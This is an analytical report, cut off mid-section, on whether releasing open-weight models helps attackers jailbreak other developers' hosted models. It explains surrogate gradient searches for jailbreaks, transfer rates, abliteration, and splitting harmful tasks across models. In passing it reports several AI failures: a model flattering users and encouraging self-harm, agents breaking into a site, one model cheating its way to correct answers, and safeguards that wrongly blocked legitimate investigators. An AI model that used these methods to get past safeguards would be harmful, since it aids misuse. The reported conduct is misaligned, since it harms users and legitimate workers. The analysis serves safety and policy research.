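# The cost an open-weight model release can impose on other developers' misuse safeguards

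## What open weights, hosted models and their safeguards are

An AI language model calculates its output from an input using a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and the finished list contains nearly all of the model's abilities. Amazon's Ergo, a model for programming and office work, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them to process each token (a word or a piece of one), according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

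A company that has trained a model can publish its weights online, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Other companies keep the weights on servers they control and let users reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. The developer of such a hosted model can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer scale, on which some hosted developers also let customers retrain a model through the service without handing over the weights. "Open source" is a common but loose name for open-weight models. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

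Most of the argument about open-weight models concerns what people do with the downloaded model, but an attacker can also study that model at leisure and use what they learn against a model that another company hosts behind safeguards. If publication makes such attacks easier, the harm falls on that company and the victims of the misuse, not on the publisher. People disagree about whether this harm is significant and who should bear it.

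### What a download permits

Someone who runs a model on their own machines can send it as many inputs as the hardware will process, without anyone else having to see them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hardware can be expensive. By its figures from early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. But users could rent processors from a cloud company instead, and some small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. By October 2026, Meta was advertising that its new Muse Spark Open would run on two Mac Studio desktops (Anews, *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition*, 2026). An attacker with little money can therefore still practise on an open model, though it may have to be a smaller one than they would like.

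Anyone who holds the weights can also see every intermediate calculation. When a model on a hosted service refuses a request for a poison recipe, the user typically sees little beyond the refusal. A user with the weights can compute how likely the model was to comply, and can also compute the gradient, which is the rate at which that likelihood changes as each part of the input changes. If x is the harmful request and y is the opening of a helpful answer ("Sure, here is how"), a program can search for extra text s that maximizes p(y | x, s), the probability of y given x and s. The program tries thousands of small edits to s and keeps the ones that raise this probability, until the model stops refusing. An input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse is called a jailbreak, and this search is one way to produce one.

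Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. Further training on harmful examples can stop it from refusing requests, and so can "abliteration", a technique that edits the weights to suppress refusals. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated". Many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals. Any separate filter that the developer ships with the model is even easier to bypass, since the user can leave it switched off.

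Finally, the developer of an open-weight model has no user accounts to ban and cannot recall the model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

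### The safeguards on a hosted model

Developers of hosted models layer several safeguards, so an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. Attackers can test attacks on their own hardware much more fully against some safeguards than others.

| Safeguard | How it works | What an attacker can rehearse on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model itself to turn down harmful requests | Much of it, since most open-weight chat models have had similar training |
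| Input and output classifiers | Separate models scan requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful | Only an imitation. The attacker can build a stand-in but cannot see the developer's own classifier or where it draws the line |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for signs of misuse across conversations and accounts | Nothing |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer limits who may use the model and closes the accounts of abusers | Nothing |

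CBS News reports a case that illustrates the lower half of the table. Anthropic, whose Claude models run only as a hosted service, found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic also restricts one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass its verification programmes, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

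These safeguards do not make a hosted model secure. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. Each failed attempt on a hosted service may leave a trace that leads to a ban. Attackers can reduce this risk by doing most of their trial and error on a model they run themselves, where a failed attempt costs only a little electricity and the hosted model's developer can't see it.

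The developer of a hosted model also can't tighten its classifiers until nothing harmful gets through, because they would block legitimate work too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Claude Opus and Fable blocked the company's investigators from analysing the malicious code because the safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead. Stricter safeguards drive away legitimate customers, and that lost business is part of the cost of defence, along with engineers' time.

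### Attacking one model by way of another

In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders can attack an open-weight model either way, but they can normally use only black-box attacks against a hosted model, whose developer can monitor what they send.

An attacker can get around this restriction by using another developer's model. Suppose developer A publishes the weights of a good chat model, and developer B hosts a stronger one behind all the safeguards in the table. An attacker who wants B's model to help with something B forbids can download A's model and run a white-box search for jailbreaks on it. They discard the ones that fail and perhaps test the rest against their own imitation of B's classifiers. Then they open an account with B and send only the best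 candidates. B sees at most this last step, and A learns nothing about the attack.

In this arrangement A's model is the surrogate, the open-weight model on which the attacker develops the attack. Transfer is the success on B's model of an attack developed on A's. The transfer rate is the share of harmful requests for which the transferred attack succeeds on the target:

transfer rate = requests for which the attack works on B's model ÷ all harmful requests tried

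The transfer rate depends on which requests are in the denominator. If an attacker starts with 100 harmful requests and finds jailbreaks for 80 of them on A's model, and 20 of those also work on B's, the transfer rate is 20% of all requests but 25% of the requests that worked on A's model.

A high transfer rate does not by itself show that the surrogate made much difference, because the attacker might have found something just as good by working on B's model directly. What matters for the cost is the surrogate uplift, the fall in the cost of a successful attack that is due to having the surrogate. If a successful attack on B would take $5,000 of labour, computing and lost accounts without A's weights and $3,000 with them, the uplift is $2,000. (The figures are invented.)

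Bengio and colleagues mention this route in their chapter on open weights. They write that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, and that these are harder to find by running the closed models alone because providers control and monitor their use. They spend two sentences on the point and cite one source, which they mark as industry-affiliated. This shows that the concern is recognised, but they don't say how large it is.

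### Two harms from the same release

The far more familiar harm is direct misuse, in which someone removes the refusals from A's model, or persuades it not to refuse, and uses that model to do damage. CBS News reports a demonstration by Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems. A Mindgard researcher interfered with the system instructions of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and convinced the model that it was running in a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. The exercise took a week and involved no other company's model, so it is not evidence about the harm to B.

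The cross-firm cost is the extra misuse and extra defence spending that A's release causes at other developers' hosted models, such as B's. An attacker who strips the safeguards from A's model is still limited by that model's abilities, whereas a successful attack on B gives the attacker the abilities of B's model, which may be considerably greater. The cross-firm cost therefore depends on a gap in ability between the two models. If A's model were as good as B's at the attacker's task, the attacker could strip A's model and would not need to attack B.

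A remedy for direct misuse of an open-weight model also does not necessarily stop attackers from using it to practise jailbreaking other models. Casper and colleagues report that developers can substantially reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats by filtering its training data. Such a model might give poor advice on weapons even after someone removed its refusals. But it would presumably still refuse requests in much the way other chat models do, so attackers could still practise getting past those refusals. Tests for direct misuse have the same limitation. OpenAI reported that adversarially retrained versions of its gpt-oss models did not reach its high capability thresholds. That result is reassuring about direct misuse of gpt-oss, but it does not show whether gpt-oss helps anyone jailbreak Claude.

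Economists would call the cross-firm cost an externality, which is a cost or benefit that a decision brings to others without any payment between them and the decision-maker. For example, a bar that plays loud music late at night sells more drinks, but its neighbours lose sleep and buy thicker windows. Neither the lost sleep nor the windows appear in the bar's accounts unless somebody makes it pay. For A and B, the extra misuse corresponds to the lost sleep, and B's extra spending on defence corresponds to the windows.

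The definition also covers benefits, and B may get some. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models allow people to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

Policymakers most often assess open releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond the baseline of what existing models and other technologies already allow.

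### Who publishes and who hosts in late 2026

Chinese companies, mainly DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, led open-weight publishing for most of 2026. American firms then began to catch up. Nvidia and Reflection released models for business use in October, as PYMNTS reported in *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, and Amazon (2026) published Ergo on 1 December. Europe has Mistral, whose Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. The leading developers of hosted models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all released new flagship models in November that outsiders cannot download.

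Many large developers release some models with open weights and host others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the weights of some models but keep their best ones hosted. Alibaba publishes models in its Qwen series but offers Qwen4-Max only through its service. In October, Meta announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and published Muse Spark Open three days later. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

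A and B are therefore roles, and one company can play both. If attacks transfer more easily between similar models, attacks practised on Muse Spark Open could threaten Meta's own Wonder most, and Meta would then bear part of the harm itself. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, sells access to both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several Chinese open-weight models, so an attacker could practise on Ergo and then attack Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock.

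How much an attacker gains by targeting a hosted model instead of using an open-weight one depends on the gap in ability between them, and estimates of that gap vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware relayed an estimate in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag of Chinese models might grow to nine months. The article put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on a widely used index of model ability and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model, at 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for some of the difference.

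The gap also varies with the task. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 77.9 to 71.2 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, but loses by 35.7 to 67.9 on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work. An attacker therefore has little reason to use a hosted model for ordinary code, but still has a strong reason to use one for help with science.

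## The case that a release puts an unpaid cost on other developers

An early, brief statement of this view appears in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which lists using a model's weights to find jailbreaks among the ways that publishing the model can help people misuse it. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The method also worked against hosted models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues took this as a sign that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others".

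One experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, and the companies have long since replaced the hosted models involved. Seger and colleagues did not develop the point much either. Their executive summary recommends that developers assess how someone might fine-tune or otherwise alter a model before publishing it, but none of its recommendations mentions other companies' models.

A year later, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis et al., 2024), a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, listed the problem separately from harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models. Gipiškis and colleagues write that an attack developed on an open model can in some cases work on a closed one despite the provider's defences, and that attackers can generate such attacks automatically. They cite one source for this, very probably the same 2023 experiment, so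 the two works should count as one piece of evidence.

### The argument in steps

Neither work goes into who pays for the damage. The strongest version of the case adds that part and runs as follows:

1. Published weights make it cheaper to search for jailbreaks.
2. Some of the jailbreaks that attackers find this way also work on other companies' hosted models.
3. The developers of those hosted models therefore face more misuse, spend more on preventing it, or both.
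4. The company that published the weights pays for neither the misuse nor the prevention.
5. It therefore publishes more readily than it would if it had to pay.

Open weights almost certainly make it easier to search for attacks. Whether they also make it easier to attack a hosted model successfully depends on how well those attacks transfer to it, which has to be tested.

The argument can work even if transfer is unreliable. Suppose an attacker develops fifty jailbreaks on A's open model and tries them all on B's hosted model, where each has a 2% chance of working. If the chances are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The true figure would probably be lower, because jailbreaks from the same search resemble each other and tend to fail together, and B might close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. Still, a transfer rate that looks negligible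 can be enough for a patient attacker with several accounts.

Seger and colleagues' discussion of repairs gives some support to the claim about B's costs. Developers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty code. Flaws in AI models take more time and money to research, and the fixes are often neither simple nor easy to put in place. If B blocks one jailbreak, closely related ones may still work.

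### Adding up the cost

The cross-firm cost of a release by developer A is a sum over all the other developers that host models:

C_A = Σ_{j≠A} (ΔH_j + ΔD_j)

C_A is the cross-firm cost, measured in money. The letter j stands for each hosted developer, and "j≠A" means the sum leaves out A. H_j is the harm people do with the help of j's hosted model, whoever suffers it. D_j is j's spending on defence plus the legitimate business it loses when its safeguards block too much. Δ means "the change due to the release", so ΔH_j is the harm through j's model in a world where A published the weights minus the harm in an otherwise identical world where A did not.

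The two terms partly substitute for each other. If B responds to A's release by spending heavily on better classifiers, misuse of B's model may not rise, in which case the whole cost is the spending. The release may therefore have cost B money even if the number of incidents at B stays steady.

ΔH_j can also be negative, because some people who would have tried to jailbreak B's model may decide that A's is good enough and use that instead. The harm they do then belongs under direct misuse of A's model, and B is better off.

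In practice, the Δ is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. D_j includes the cost of stopping such operations and strengthening the safeguards afterwards. But Anthropic would need most of these defences even if nobody had ever published a model's weights, and the cross-firm cost includes only the additional spending that a release causes.

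Suppose, using invented figures, that A expects to gain $3 million from publishing, through reputation and sales of related services. The release adds $2 million of harm and $1 million of defence spending at one hosted developer, $1 million of harm and $500,000 of defence spending at a second, and $500,000 of defence spending at a third. The cross-firm cost is $5 million. A will publish because it keeps the $3 million and pays none of that cost. If A had to pay the cost, it would not publish. If it expected to gain $10 million, it would publish either way. Not having to pay therefore changes A's decision only if its gain from publishing is smaller than the cost to the others.

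It also doesn't follow that A should have kept the weights to itself. A ignores the cost to other developers, but it may well also ignore a larger benefit to users who download the model for free, since A isn't paid for that benefit. If the benefit were worth $4 million, society would gain $2 million from the release despite the harm to the other developers.

### Surrogate, helper and partner

A published model can add to the misuse of a hosted one in three ways. Seger and colleagues had in mind one of these, its use as a surrogate for the hosted model. A surrogate presumably works best when it resembles the hosted model, for example because their developers trained them on similar data or taught them to refuse in similar ways. It doesn't have to be especially capable, since the attacker isn't asking it for advice.

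An attacker can also remove an open model's refusals and use it to draft and revise jailbreak attempts against a hosted model, a task that a well-protected hosted model should refuse. For this purpose, the open model's capability matters more than its similarity to the target.

A model can lose its refusals without losing much of that ability. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers used abliteration to weaken the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and that it could still perform most of its normal tasks. A helper of this kind becomes more useful as open models improve, even if developers of hosted models make their models different enough that jailbreaks no longer transfer. But any hosted model with lax safeguards could do the same work, so open weights account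 for only part of the help.

Finally, someone can misuse an open model together with a hosted one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that someone can split a harmful task into parts, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy but openly malicious parts to a weaker model without effective safeguards. In their tests, combining models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone.

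In this arrangement the hosted model answers questions that its developer is happy for it to answer. Nobody jailbreaks it, and a test of transfer between the two models would find nothing. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned frontier model can enable misuse without producing anything malicious. The misuse still counts toward the cross-firm cost defined above, because it happens with the help of B's model and would not have happened without A's.

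But the blame is less clear than with a stolen jailbreak, since taking away B's model would have prevented the harm just as well. B's options for defence are also worse. It can try to recognise when innocent-looking questions are part of a harmful project, or refuse more such questions, which annoys the many customers who have good reasons for asking them.

### A comparison with airline baggage

Economists have studied a similar problem, which they call interdependent security. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal published the standard model in 2003, using airlines as an example. In the model, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags transferred from other airlines and does not rescreen them. A careful airline can therefore lose a plane because a careless one let a bomb through.

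Let c be the cost of screening, p the probability that an airline that doesn't screen loses a plane to one of its own passengers' bags, q the probability that a bag from a partner airline that doesn't screen destroys the plane, and L the loss. If the other airline screens, screening is worth paying for whenever c < pL. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth paying for only when c < p(1 − q)L, because one of the other airline's bags may destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore has less reason to screen when the other doesn't, and both may end up not screening even though both would prefer that both screened.

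Open-weight releases resemble this in one respect, which is that a company's security depends partly on decisions by another company that doesn't bear the full consequences. In other respects the comparison fails:

- **Who is at risk.** Every airline in the model has planes to lose, so each has some reason of its own to screen. A developer that publishes weights and hosts nothing is more like an airline without planes. No jailbreak of a hosted model costs it anything, and other companies' care gives it no new reason to be careful.
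- **What the victim can do.** The airline doesn't check transferred bags, but B can check every request that reaches its model, wherever the attacker developed it. B's own spending therefore does protect it against attacks developed on A's model. A's release may give B a reason to spend more on defence, whereas a careless partner gives an airline a reason to spend less.
- **What the source of the risk can do.** An airline that screens its bags protects the next airline directly. A can't do the equivalent by training its model to refuse more firmly, since the weights remain in attackers' hands. A model that refuses much as B's does might even make a better surrogate.

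The airline model supports the claim that A neglects B's losses, but not the further conclusion that everyone will underinvest in security.

### Why the cost lasts

Suppose attackers use A's model to develop a jailbreak and then use it against B's model. B notices the jailbreak and blocks it, but A cannot ban the attackers or recall its own model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such options as permanently lost. The attackers can therefore use the same copy of A's model to look for a new jailbreak that gets past B's fix.

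Releasing an improved version of A's model would not help much either. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer can't make anyone install an update, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the old version.

A can therefore reduce the cost only before it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. Such a delay could help B prepare, provided B was among the partners or the partners shared what they found.

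The cost can fall over time. B will replace its model, and attacks developed on A's model may work less well on the replacement. Attackers will also move on to newer open models, and A's weights will then make little difference, even though they remain available.

### Companies that publish and host

The sum for C_A leaves out A's own hosted models. If A has any, attackers can use its published weights to attack them too, so A bears part of the resulting cost. A pays for all the extra defence its own service needs, but most of the harm from successful attacks still falls on outsiders. If five developers, including A, hosted equally exposed models, A would bear at most a fifth of the total cost. A therefore has some reason to be careful, but much less than if it had to bear the whole cost.

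The size of this share depends on what A hosts. Seger and colleagues note that weights can help attackers jailbreak unmodified copies of the same model, so a company is most exposed when it hosts exactly what it publishes, as Z.ai does with GLM-5.3. Reporting on the launch in August 2026, Baptista and Chen wrote that the company said it had added request screening and monitoring, and that critics replied that these are harder to enforce once the weights are out. But few attackers would try to defeat the screening on Z.ai's service when they can run the same model on their own machines. Z.ai may therefore spend very little on defending its hosted copy, even if it loses control of GLM-5.3 altogether.

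A company that publishes a weaker model and hosts a stronger relative, as Meta may do with Muse Spark Open and Wonder, has more to lose. The published model gives attackers a good surrogate for the hosted one, and the hosted model's greater strength gives them a reason to use it. The company therefore has its own reason to limit what it publishes, or at least to train the two models differently. This incentive is weakest for a company that only publishes models, because its releases put only other developers at risk.

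### What hosted developers say about rivals' releases

In their best-known statements on open weights, hosted developers complain about something other than any cost that other companies' releases impose on them. One might expect them to complain about that cost if it were large.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, was collecting comments on open models. OpenAI (2024) told it that malicious users could fine-tune a published model to make it more dangerous and remove its safeguards. To show what a hosted service makes possible, OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI.

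All of this is direct misuse. OpenAI did not mention that one company's weights might help people attack another company's model. It came closest when it suggested that the developer of a severely risky model might warn infrastructure providers before a wide release, as security researchers warn the makers of faulty software. The same idea would extend naturally to other AI developers, but OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI had itself published weights by then, including those of the image model CLIP and the speech model Whisper.

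The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, used language closer to the economic argument in its comment on the same day. MIRI (2024) wrote that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them. This is a complaint about an externality that falls on the public at large, and MIRI did not discuss rival developers.

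Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter in July 2026. Its discussion of the dangers of open weights is also about direct misuse. Amodei worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, that guardrails on open models are very difficult to apply, and that nobody can withdraw the weights. He raises one complaint about other companies, which is that they distill hosted models, training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. He says nothing about their releases making hosted models easier to attack, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

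Anthropic returned to the subject in September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers' main stated concern is again direct misuse, because the release makes malicious actors much more capable of cyberattacks. They also report that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. This is mildly reassuring about B's position, but the attacks were simple bypasses and did not come from a long search on GLM-5.3's weights.

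OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 with a similar warning. He said in August that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Yet OpenAI had signed the letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

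These companies don't make this complaint, which is some evidence against the case. Anthropic in particular publishes little in favour of its rivals' open models and would benefit commercially from another argument against them. But B usually can't tell where an attacker developed a jailbreak, and it may not want to advertise that people can defeat its safeguards by practising on a freely downloadable model. By complaining, OpenAI and Google would also draw attention to a cost that their own releases might impose on others.

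## The case that one release adds little to the attacker's means

Hosted developers may say little about the harm rivals' open releases do to their safeguards because that harm is small. Seger, Gipiškis, Bengio and their respective colleagues all discuss it directly and treat it as a concern. Defenders of open models mostly argue about direct misuse, so a sceptic has to build the case that the harm is small from premises those defenders put forward for another purpose.

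Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) supply the most material for this case in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. They dispute four common claims: that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards, that developers can always cut off access to them, that regulation can make those developers safer, and that a model's provider must deal with every safety problem. In their view, the risks of open models are "sometimes exaggerated, possibly motivated by the economic interests of market leaders". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports the view of open-weight supporters that bad people will get such models regardless. Neither source discusses attacks developed on an open model and then used on a hosted one.

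### Attackers already have surrogates

If A withholds its weights, an attacker can still practise on another company's model. Epoch AI's table of models includes seven open-weight releases between November 2025 and April 2026, from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Google DeepMind. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral published those of Large 4 in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Weights can also leak. Eiras and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter Mistral model that an early customer leaked.

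Amazon's Ergo shows how little a release can add to an attacker's means. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Ergo 323 points on an index that allows comparison over time. It gives 337 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released four weeks before Ergo's. An attacker who wanted a capable open model to help write jailbreaks already had a better one. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this reasoning about marginal risk to open models in 2024.

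The best reply is that surrogates are not interchangeable, because resemblance to the target matters more than capability. If Ergo refuses requests much as the American hosted models do, it could be a better surrogate for them than Kimi despite its lower score. Only testing how well attacks transfer from each surrogate to those models would settle that. Developers of hosted models also replace them often, and attackers may need new surrogates to keep up.

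The abundance of surrogates may excuse one more release, but it does not show that the releases are harmless taken together. Suppose twenty companies publish similar models. Each can truthfully say that attackers would have had nineteen others to practise on without its release, but if all twenty had held back, attackers would have had none.

### People break hosted models without any weights

An attacker can also skip the surrogate and work on the hosted model directly. According to Eiras and colleagues, researchers had bypassed the safeguards of closed models by early 2024 by retraining a model through the developer's own service, telling it to repeat a word, writing to it in cipher, or giving it instructions in another language. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News in May 2026, notes that people can get a chatbot to comply with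 a request it would otherwise refuse by phrasing it as a poem.

A program can do the same work without a gradient by sending a prompt, reading the refusal, rewording the prompt and trying again. If sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time within ten attempts, as Bengio's 2025 update reported, a surrogate can't save them many attempts.

Let c_d be the cost of a successful direct attack and c_s the cost of one that uses a surrogate. The attacker chooses the cheaper method, so

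surrogate uplift = c_d − min(c_d, c_s)

The uplift cannot exceed c_d. If someone can jailbreak B's model in an afternoon for $50, anything A publishes can save them at most that much.

But this limit is low only while B's safeguards are weak. Each improvement to B's defenses against direct attacks raises c_d, so a surrogate can save the attacker more. The examples that Eiras and colleagues list are also old. Simple techniques failed against Claude in tests by Fasano and colleagues, which suggests that a few cipher tricks are no longer enough against every hosted model, though Anthropic has an interest in that result.

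The first study that Eiras and colleagues cite for the weakness of closed models is the 2023 experiment with Vicuna and LLaMA-2, which relied on open weights. It shows that closed models can be broken, but not that attackers can break them without surrogates. Even an attacker who works on B's model directly may want an open model stripped of its safeguards to do the rewording.

### A stripped open model may be enough

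The NPR report describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum. One user asked how to get around an AI model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another recommended Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. Someone who follows this advice doesn't need to jailbreak Claude or GPT-6, because they can use a model that doesn't refuse.

Such stripped models are easy to make and find. Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, and CBS News counted more than 8,000. These counts don't measure supply very well, because they leave out models that people stripped by other methods or never uploaded. They also don't show how often anyone misuses a stripped model.

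The substitution works only if the open model is good enough for the job, and some are good enough for serious attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have read the files and stolen the saved passwords of a user who opened a malicious web page. Kumari reports a cheaper case, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention.

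The attacker may not even have to remove the model's safeguards. The security company Irregular gave the official version of GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks to carry out, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

Open models can also be cheaper to use. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost of a long simulated attack at the developers' advertised prices. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

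For any task that an open model can do, then, this is a strong argument. Let d be the difficulty of the task, K_o the hardest task that the best open model can do, and K_h the hardest that the best hosted model can do. If d is at most K_o, a misuser can use a stripped open model and leave B alone. If d is greater than K_h, no model helps. The misuser has a strong reason to attack a hosted model only when

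K_o < d ≤ K_h

The best reply to the sceptic is that as long as hosted models lead, there will be some tasks that they can do and open-weight models can't. Most of the harm to other developers' safeguards should therefore come from tasks in this capability gap, and the amount of harm depends on how wide the gap is and which tasks fall in it.

### How wide the gap is

Researchers usually express the gap between open and hosted models as a lag, the time since hosted models reached the level open models have now. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many tests of ability. Raschka uses a different index and looks for the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score. AISI tests only cyber skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index of cyber skills. Mozilla compares the length of tasks models can complete.

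| Source and date | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days, or about 3 months |

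The lag changes from week to week. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may also have had private models at those levels earlier, though outsiders can't attack a model they can't reach.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The lag in AISI's internal tests had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the cyber lag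 had narrowed, although there is no sign in Barry's later figure that it kept narrowing.

Mozilla's comparison makes it easier to see what a lag of four months means. It uses data from METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that closed models can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months in Mozilla's fit. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

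2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

For Claude Opus 4.6 that length was about 12 hours, and 12 ÷ 1.74 is about 7. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks under 8 hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Both limits have since risen with newer models. The calculation is also based on ordinary work, mostly in software, and an attacker's tasks may not follow the same curve.

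Measuring the lag in months can also understate the difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

All these figures describe the best open models, which many misusers can't run at home. The head of the security company Alice told NPR that a $400 laptop is enough to strip a model's safeguards, but that must mean a small model, since a trillion-parameter one such as Ergo won't fit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. For someone with a single home computer, the gap may therefore be closer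 to a year than to four months, unless they rent better hardware.

### What lies inside the gap

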